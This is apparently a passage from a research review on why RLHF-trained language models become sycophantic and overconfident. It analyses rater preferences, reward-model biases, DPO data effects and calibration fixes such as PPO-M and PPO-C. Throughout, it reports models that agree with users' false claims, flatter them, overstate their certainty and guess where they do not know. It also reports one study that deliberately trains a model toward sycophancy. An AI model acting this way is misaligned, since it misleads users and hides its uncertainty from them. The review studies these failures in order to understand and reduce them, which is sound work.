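The assistants of 2023 therefore did agree too much. But all five had been trained partly with human feedback, so the study could not compare them with an assistant trained without it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 more recent models with messages that pressed for agreement with false, disputed or unverifiable claims. The share of replies that agreed when they should have objected ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88%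 for the worst. All 14 are finished assistants, so this wide range suggests that the details of their training matter a great deal.

### What 15,000 comparisons rewarded

To find out what raters liked, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of the data that Anthropic had collected in 2022. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features. These included which response was more truthful, more assertive, friendlier, or closer to the views that the user had stated or implied. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from the features:

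P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of that feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that the raters' choices imply for that feature when the other features are equal. The function σ is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the sum acts as a reward gap broken down by feature. On comparisons held back for testing, the formula predicted 71.3% of choices, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

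Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The effect was still small, because no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A response that matched the user's views better than an otherwise equal one would therefore win at most about 56% of the time. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

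This analysis can't show that raters rewarded sycophancy, because the feature is too broad. Replies that match the user's preferences include both a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian and an endorsement of a conspiracy theory the user believes. The formula doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. It holds truthfulness equal, but only as GPT-4 judged it. Users are often right, so where GPT-4 misjudged the facts, the analysis may have counted some of the raters' preference for accuracy as a preference for agreement.

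### Corrections against convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also built a test in which the user was always meant to be wrong. They took about half of its 266 misconceptions from TruthfulQA and a podcast about health myths, and had GPT-4 propose the rest. They then sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claim that the sun looks yellow from space.

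For each misconception, the researchers compared a sycophantic reply with two kinds of correction. One was a bare statement, written by a person, that the user was wrong. The other, written by a language model, also explained why. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

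The 95% figure is better known but less informative. It comes from comparing a full, persuasive reply with a correction that gave no detail, and reward models of that period tended to favour length and detail regardless of content. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but the researchers deliberately made it hard. To imitate a very capable model that was trying to please, they generated 4,096 candidates for each sycophantic reply and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The result therefore applies to strong flattery and doesn't show how often the reward model would prefer ordinary flattery.

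Some of the hardest items are also debatable. One supposed misconception is that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", which is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers called the collection a proof of concept and acknowledged that some statements might be true.

Crowd workers compared the same kind of pair, a sycophantic reply and an explained correction, with five people judging each. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had written the prompt, and they were not allowed to look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show that people can fail to recognise a convincing falsehood, not that people like hearing their own views repeated.

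### What happened when Anthropic optimised for the reward

If the reward model favoured sycophancy, stronger optimisation should have produced more of it. To test this, Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model. They also measured sycophancy at points during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, and repeated those measurements on an older model with 52 billion parameters.

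| Form of sycophancy | Best-of-N, Claude 2's reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback that follows the user's taste | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answers that follow the user's suggestion | Fell | Did not rise | Rose |
| Repeating the user's mistake about a poem | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only the biased feedback rose every time. The other two forms fell under best-of-N, whereas a general preference for agreement would have raised them. This fits the tasks, because a rater or reward model can sometimes recognise a wrong answer to a factual question, but there is no correct review of a poem.

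The researchers then added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's promise to give them, to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. Picking responses by these altered scores led to less sycophancy than picking them by the ordinary scores. The reward model could evidently distinguish sycophantic from truthful responses to some extent, but its ordinary scores did not fully reflect that ability.

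Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it away, which did not happen. Raters, or the reward model that learned from them, may therefore have failed to remove sycophancy that came from earlier training.

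### Agreement with users who are right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the raters' choices, taking into account whether the user's claims were valid, which the earlier analysis had not done. They had a language model identify each claim a user made and assign it to a category such as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. Their paper's example of an invalid claim is that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The model also rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers define inappropriate agreement as failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

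They applied this to three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF is the public version of Anthropic's 2022 data. Chatbot Arena is an open website where visitors vote between two responses, usually from different models. Community Alignment contains choices that people in five countries made among four responses. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one. The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

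| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Margin, all claims** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
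| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three collections chose the more agreeable response slightly more often, but much of that preference was harmless. In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement by 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and by 3.4 when the user had made an invalid moral claim. Sharma and colleagues had found that raters rewarded agreement in the same data, and these margins suggest that some of it was agreement with users who were right.

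The researchers also counted how often responses challenged users without good reason. Preferred responses did this less often than rejected ones, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. They agreed inappropriately more often, by 2.0 and 2.3 points. Raters disliked unwarranted challenges at least as much as they liked inappropriate agreement. A developer who trained a model to agree less, regardless of who was right, would make it challenge users without good reason more often, which raters were right to dislike.

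Chatbot Arena is the exception. When users made invalid claims about moral questions or their dealings with other people, the preferred response was more agreeable by a margin of 23.4 points, the largest the paper reports for its three full collections. Users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement also chose agreeable responses more often.

### Why the collections differ

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters had different roles in the three projects. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question and vote for the answer they like. Anthropic's crowd workers also took the position of a user, but they were paid to choose the more helpful response. Community Alignment was designed to study how people's values differ, which may have encouraged its raters to consider what makes a response good and not just which one they enjoyed.

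The same pattern could also arise because Chatbot Arena compares responses from different models, which tend to differ more than responses from one model and so give voters more opportunity to show a preference. That can't be the whole explanation. With ties excluded, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% in Community Alignment. Language doesn't explain the difference either, because the margin in Community Alignment's English conversations was just 0.7 points.

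Community Alignment also has more conversations about morality and users' views of themselves, whereas HH-RLHF consists mainly of factual ones. Community Alignment's raters did not always resist false claims. Among those in the United States, preferred responses to invalid factual claims were more agreeable by 10.1 points, on 375 comparisons. Three of the Meta paper's authors also helped to create Community Alignment, so an outside replication would be useful. To isolate the effect of the protocol, a developer would have to give similar people the same pairs of responses with different instructions.

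All these figures depend on a language model's grading. On 299 test responses, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. In all 24 errors, the model found inappropriate agreement where the human majority did not, so it probably overstates how common such agreement is. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other models as graders. Any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more validating, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of response pairs. Even so, the overall margins were positive with all three, at 7 to 11 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points for Community Alignment.

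The totals are therefore more reliable than the results for individual categories of claim. The paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons. In a category barely above that threshold, chance alone could easily move the margin by 10 points. A grader that shares a popular misconception will also record a false claim as valid and count agreement with it as appropriate, which is the error the study is meant to detect.

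### Warmth and agreement

Advice about personal problems seldom has a right answer to check against. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, studies social sycophancy, its term for protecting the image users want to have of themselves. The researchers found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of preference data and compared the preferred responses with the rejected ones. The preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to recommend indirect action or to accept the user's framing of the situation.

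The last result matters most to the dispute. If someone asks how to make a selfish flatmate apologise, a reply can be kind about the quarrel and still question whether the flatmate was selfish. These raters seem to have rewarded replies for being kind but not for accepting the user's account. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also say the differences Cheng's team found were small.

*FIGS* (2026), a later test of sycophancy, criticises *ELEPHANT* for treating warmth as a sign of sycophancy. Its researchers wrote deliberately cold replies that passed all three *ELEPHANT* measures they examined, but most of these replies failed the *FIGS* test of whether a response gives the user appropriate emotional support. The preference for validation in Cheng's data may therefore be only a preference for good manners. That preference could still do harm if a reward model learned to treat sympathy and endorsement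 as the same thing.

### From a small preference to a common behaviour

An advantage of 6 percentage points can greatly increase how often a model agrees with false claims. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that wins 56% of the time gets about 0.24 more reward. If a base policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, training it to the exact solution at β = 10 would raise that to 83%.

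When the user is wrong, the two responses can't be equal in every other way, as the calculation assumes, because the correction is more truthful. If raters gave truthfulness the same weight as agreement, the two would cancel and training would change nothing. Raters' preference for agreement therefore produces sycophancy only when it outweighs their preference for truth, and they can act on that second preference only when they recognise which response is more truthful.

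The Meta figures can be used to estimate this more directly. In most pairs, the grader found inappropriate agreement in both responses or in neither. When it found inappropriate agreement in only one, raters chose that response about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two rates are close to the 55% vote for the false reply in the Great Wall example, where training at β = 10 led to 76% agreement. With Community Alignment's rate, the same training would hardly change how often the model agrees.

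These percentages still don't show that raters chose responses because they agreed with the user, since those responses may also have been longer or better written. Pooling thousands of prompts also hides differences between them. Raters may reject blatant falsehoods almost unanimously but be divided on subtle ones. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested also varied by prompt, favouring correction on most and agreement on a large minority.

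A reward model can also learn a harmful preference for agreement from raters who always choose correctly. Suppose that users in the training data were right nine times out of ten. These raters would then prefer the agreeing response in 90% of the pairs. A reward model that couldn't tell true claims from false ones would best predict their choices by rewarding agreement, much as earlier reward models turned a slight advantage for long answers into a strong preference for length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they examined the ratings without training a model on them. Sharma and colleagues followed models through training, and their mixed results give reason to doubt that a small preference for agreement always grows.

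### Sycophancy before the ratings

Pretraining could teach a model to agree with users even without raters. People who reply to each other online often share opinions, so a model that predicts text well may learn to continue a message with the same opinions. Perez and colleagues tested a related idea in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using multiple-choice questions in which users introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics or philosophy. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would prefer. One explanation is that larger models are better at predicting what such a user would say next.

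Supervised fine-tuning may also cause sycophancy. If the example responses go along with the user's assumptions, a model that imitates them will do the same. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three openly published models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, across their training stages. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any training on preferences, generally produced the largest single increase in sycophancy.

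Studies of base models, which have had only pretraining, disagree about where the habit of agreeing with users starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, base models scored lowest for sycophancy on opinion questions like those of Perez and colleagues, but high for abandoning correct answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found nearly the opposite: base models rarely gave up a correct answer when a user merely challenged it, but models did so after later training.

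Base models are hard to test because many of their responses to requests for advice are repetitive or irrelevant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* kept only coherent and relevant responses to such requests, which meant discarding more than half of what the base models had written.

Counting changed answers, the usual measure of sycophancy, can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that it mixes up how much a user's claim influences a model with how confident the model already was. Suppose a user's objection cuts the odds a model gives the right answer to a third of what they were. A model that was 60% sure falls to 33% and changes its answer, while one that was 90% sure falls to 75% and keeps it. Both gave the user's opinion the same weight, but only the first would count as sycophantic. Across 13 base and trained models, the researchers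 found that later training changed the models' confidence far more than it changed the influence of the user's opinion. Some of the rises and falls in sycophancy reported by other studies may therefore reflect changes in confidence rather than in deference to users.

### Preference training without human raters

When sycophancy rises during training on preferences, people's preferences may not be the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 after each stage of its later training. The model gave in to users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it.

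No human rater chose the preferred responses for that stage. For most pairs, OLMo 3's developers took the preferred response from a strong model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a weak model with 0.6 billion, assuming the strong model's answer would be better. For the other pairs, they had GPT judge which response was better. The researchers trained one new version of OLMo 3 on each type of pair. Training on the pairs judged by GPT produced less than half of the original increase, while training on the pairs from strong and weak models produced a larger increase than the original.

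Their proposed explanation is that DPO teaches a model to resemble the source of the preferred responses and to differ from the source of the rejected ones. If the strong model gives in to users more often than the weak one, the trained model picks up that tendency, even from responses that have nothing to do with agreement. The ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) looked for sycophancy in the OLMo 3 preference data itself and could not find it.

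This finding partly conflicts with *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which gives supervised fine-tuning a larger role, and the choice of test may explain why. In the DPO studies, the user challenges an answer with a message such as "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." A model that has become better at following instructions might obey that instruction without giving any weight to the user's opinion.

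The OLMo 3 results show that comparing a model before and after preference training isn't enough to establish that raters caused a change. But the results don't rule out an influence from human raters, because the strong model had been through its own training. If human ratings made that model more sycophantic, OLMo 3 could have inherited the effect.

### What the model knows about the user

Information about the user can also make a finished model more or less sycophantic. Many assistants now put a profile of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect on their 14 models with 3,298 messages written for 953 invented people.

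Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% of replies to nearly 29%, when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message. It rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

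Conversations full of personal detail raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even without a profile or when they came from a different person. A conversation of the same length about science, mathematics and programming lowered it by 1.45 points, so the length of the context was evidently not the cause.

The models' parameters were the same in every condition, so ratings can't explain why replies differed with and without a profile. Ratings might explain why the models are sensitive to profiles, if raters rewarded responses that seemed to suit the person asking, but the study doesn't test that. The researchers expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary use, because the study's invented people have clearer and more consistent opinions than real users, and its messages were written to connect with those opinions.

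In the same experiment, when the models had no profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed hostile to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are most likely to reward agreement with the user when they share the user's belief. A rater who doesn't share the belief may still choose an agreeing response because it seems kinder to the user. But if the belief is false and the rater shares it, the false reply will seem correct to the rater.

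The second motive should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because the rater then shares all of the user's misconceptions. Suppose 30% of people believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. When a user makes this claim, 90% of believers prefer the reply that agrees, as do 40% of everyone else, who like its tone and don't check the facts. If independent raters judge the replies, 55% of them will choose the false one, for a reward gap of 0.20. If the users who made the claim judge the replies themselves, 90% will choose it, and the gap rises to 2.20.

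Shapira and colleagues therefore predict that training on people's ratings of replies to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic models than training on outsiders' ratings, but they have not tested this. One of the Meta results fits the prediction. The preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was largest in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Cheng and colleagues separately found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their own conflicts.

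HH-RLHF fits this pattern less well. Anthropic's crowd workers held the conversations that they rated, yet their margin on invalid moral claims was only 3.4 points. But they were paid to write the messages and may not have believed or cared about what they wrote. If so, the deciding factor is whether raters have a stake in the claim, and writing the prompt is only a rough sign of that.

The conjecture could also be wrong because people who need the answer to their question have more to lose from a false one than a stranger does, and may check it more carefully. To test the conjecture, researchers could ask people what they believe, have them judge pairs of responses to their own prompts, and have outsiders with known beliefs judge the same pairs.

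## Do raters reward confidence?

Raters may prefer a confident reply even when the user has stated no opinion to agree with. If they do this often, training on their choices will make models sound surer than their accuracy justifies. Studies show that raters miss more errors in assertive text and tend to reject replies that express doubt. There is less evidence that they like certainty for its own sake, and overconfidence also has causes that don't involve raters.

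### Probabilities, numbers and tone

Researchers use "confidence" to mean three things. The first is the probability that a model gives to A, B, C or D as its next token when it answers a multiple-choice question. The second is the number a model states when asked how confident it is, for example from 0 to 10. The third is the tone of a reply, which might range from "I'm not sure, but that may be a myth" to "That is a myth".

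A model's probability for an answer, the confidence it states, and the tone of its reply can differ. A model asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon might give "no" a probability of 70%, state that it is 90% sure, and write a reply that expresses no doubt. Raters normally see only the reply, so their choices can change the model's tone directly but can change its probabilities or stated numbers only as a side effect.

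### How to measure calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

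The table works this out for 100 invented answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| **All** | **100** | **73** | **73%** | | **10.5 points** |

Most of the error comes from answers on which the model claims to be almost certain.

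A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful. If this model had claimed 73% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but users couldn't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUC is 1 if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and 0.5 if it carries no information. The model in the table scores about 0.60.

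ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model reports 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE equals its error rate, so getting more answers right makes it seem better calibrated, even if it is no better at identifying which answers might be wrong.

### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that RLHF harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Two of its charts, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The probabilities matched the actual rates closely after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

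Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain why pretraining produces good calibration. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that came next. If the model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct them. When a model is trained on a reward, the only such correction is the penalty for moving away from the base policy.

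Reward training can therefore distort a model's probabilities even if no rater likes confident language. Suppose a base policy gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% and another answer 30%, and the favoured answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the favoured answer 0.20 higher, training to the exact solution at β = 10 raises its probability to about 95%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

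However, the confidence a model states can differ from its token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with human feedback typically stated confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Reinforcement learning may therefore leave a model with usable information about its own accuracy, which users can get by asking how confident it is. The GPT-4 charts cover only token probabilities, so they can't show whether this is true of GPT-4.

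### Raters miss more errors in assertive text

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments with crowd workers on how tone affects raters. The prompts were for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

In the first experiment, one group checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and changes to information supplied in the prompt had a much smaller effect.

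The researchers had told the first group, but not the second, to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The second group may therefore have missed factual errors rather than noticed and forgiven them. When people in the first group gave overall scores after looking for errors, their scores followed the errors more closely.

The second experiment tested whether tone hides errors. The researchers used hidden instructions to make language models write 1,500 responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity of language. For example, they told the model to be cautious and uncertain in one instruction, and to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in another. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table shows how often each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

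| Style of response | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, although the researchers found the most there. Even people who had been told to look facts up were much less likely to question a confident claim. Hosking and colleagues found that complex language, however, made little difference to how many factual errors the workers reported.

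The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample of 300 has only about 60 responses for each of the five styles, and the researchers acknowledge that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd workers found more.

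One explanation is that raters form a general impression of a response and let it influence their other judgements. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though an off-topic response can be true. An assertive tone could have the opposite effect, creating a good impression that makes errors seem less likely.

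### Assertiveness and quality scores

More assertive responses also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did more complex ones (0.53). These correlations don't show that raters rewarded assertiveness, because good responses may sound more assured, or people who like a response may describe it as assertive.

The hidden instructions give some evidence about cause, since the researchers decided which responses would be assertive. Cautious responses received the lowest scores, and assertive ones scored slightly above those with no special instruction. But the cautious instruction was to write as if unfamiliar with the topic, which changed the content as well as the tone. When a prompt asked how to make sloe gin, the model professed ignorance in one cautious response and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who ignored tone would still have marked it down.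 The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

Hosking and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with models trained in other ways. At the same quality score, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the others. Command 52B was the least assertive for its quality; it was made by Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. The researchers see this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but they call it preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. Still, Command 52B's results suggest that a response can earn a high score without sounding especially assertive.

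### A dislike of doubt

If raters prefer assertive replies, they may like certainty or dislike doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) separated the two by searching four public collections of comparisons, one of them artificially generated, for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure".

Raters did not favour expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain". These appeared in 2.72% of preferred responses and 2.95% of rejected ones, and in direct comparisons raters chose them slightly less often than plain statements. Raters did disfavour expressions of uncertainty, which appeared in 4.47% of preferred responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose these slightly less often than either plain statements or expressions of certainty.

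This seems to conflict with the Anthropic study of sycophancy, in which assertiveness was one of the features that best predicted raters' choices. But in that study GPT-4 judged which response was more assertive overall, and a plain statement can sound assertive without claiming certainty. Zhou and colleagues found that people treat plain statements as confident. They showed 25 Americans hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened with a plain phrase such as "The answer is", about as often as when it expressed certainty. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

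Raters may also have had good reason to reject the uncertain responses. The same researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 different prompts. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with only 32% for answers that expressed doubt. At those rates, a rater who always picked a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise chose at random, would choose the certain answer about 60% of the time, even with no preference about tone. The study of raters' choices did not account for accuracy, so its results can't distinguish a dislike of doubt from a dislike of wrong answers.

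A reward model trained on the four collections penalised doubt heavily. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain phrases, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the last two imply that raters would prefer certainty to doubt about 94% of the time, but their actual preference was slight. Other reward models have similarly exaggerated small preferences for length and jargon.

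The researchers also compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. The pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the version trained with RLHF did the opposite. This fits the idea that ratings discourage doubt, although the versions may have differed in other ways.

Raters may react more strongly when a model admits that it can't help. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed people's choices in real conversations with language models and found that people clearly disliked responses in which the model admitted its limits. Such responses often leave the user without an answer, which may also explain why refusals lowered scores so much in Hosking's study. People may mark these responses down for being unhelpful, not for being honest about uncertainty, but training on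 their choices would still discourage a model from admitting what it doesn't know.

### Reward models favour high stated confidence

Reward models also respond to confidence stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models they tested consistently rated the same response higher with a high score than with a low one, even when people had rejected that response. When the researchers gave the better response a low score and the worse one a high score, the models rated the worse response higher much more often.

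Raters can't have taught this preference directly, because collections of comparisons rarely contain stated confidence scores. The reward models may instead have learned it from raters' reactions to confident and doubtful wording. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a bias in reward models, but only indirect evidence about raters.

Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model before PPO begins. The researchers made four versions of each comparison, adding a high and a low confidence score to both the chosen and the rejected response. They then trained the reward model further with this loss:

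L = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen response, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on the rejected one. This makes PPO-M easier to apply, since nobody has to know which answers are correct. But if raters preferred a confident falsehood, PPO-M would train the reward model to favor high confidence in that false answer.

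PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from a response, scores what is left, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the stated confidence, Δ is the running average, and s is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A response that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if it states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. A response that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 with 90% confidence and 0.9 with 10%. The policy therefore gets more reward when it states high confidence in responses that score above the average and low confidence in those that score below it.

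The adjustment is flawed because it changes linearly with s, the stated confidence. The policy earns the most by stating 100% when a response's expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average. Stating 70% is never the best choice, even for a response with a 70% chance of being right. Training may stop before the policy reaches these extremes, but the formula still pushes it towards them.

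The researchers tested both methods on two small models. The table gives ECE in percentage points for Llama3-8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. "PPO with scores" means ordinary PPO in which some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the uncorrected reward model scored the responses.

| Questions | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with scores | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
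| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in every row of the results table, and had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

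Much of the improvement seems to come from lowering the model's confidence in all its answers. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut ECE from 17.3 to 4.6 points compared with ordinary PPO, but AUC stayed at 0.58. The model's confidence was therefore hardly better at showing which answers were wrong.

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but their table only partly supports this. For Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered ECE on three of the four sets of questions above, probably because the model got more answers right. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%. For Mistral-7B, the other model, ordinary PPO raised ECE slightly in most of the tests with direct answers.

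The results for PPO with scores are better evidence that the reward model harms calibration. When training prompts included a request for a confidence score and the reward model could reward a high one, calibration became worse than before PPO in all four rows.

### Training a model to be sycophantic and sure

Sycophancy and overconfidence might reinforce each other, since a model that learns to endorse wrong answers may also become surer of them. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn a bonus of up to 0.5 for using words that expressed certainty.

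Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error was 9.7 points for the original model, 9.9 after neutral fine-tuning on correct answers and 10.3 after the sycophancy training. Differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 for the comparison with the original model). Sahoo acknowledges this and suggests that stronger training might produce a larger effect. Before the training began, Qwen3-8B already corrected the planted answers in two of three sampled prompts.

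The experiment also measured token probabilities, but the bonus rewarded confident words. A model could learn to write "certainly" more often without changing the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D, and this test would not detect the new wording.

Sahoo also used 200 questions with known answers to fit a correction to the models' probabilities. On the remaining 800 questions, the correction reduced the sycophantic model's ECE from 10.7 to 4.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the original model after the same correction. Developers may therefore be able to fix miscalibrated probabilities after training if they have enough questions with known answers, but the correction would not change the tone of the model's replies.

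### Why guessing pays

Models can learn to hide their doubts without raters' influence. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits doubt. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

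"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave three different wrong dates.

The argument applies to training as well as testing. When a program rewards only correct final answers, a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer. Human ratings can have the same effect under a rubric like HelpSteer's, whose lowest correctness score covered both false answers and unattempted tasks.

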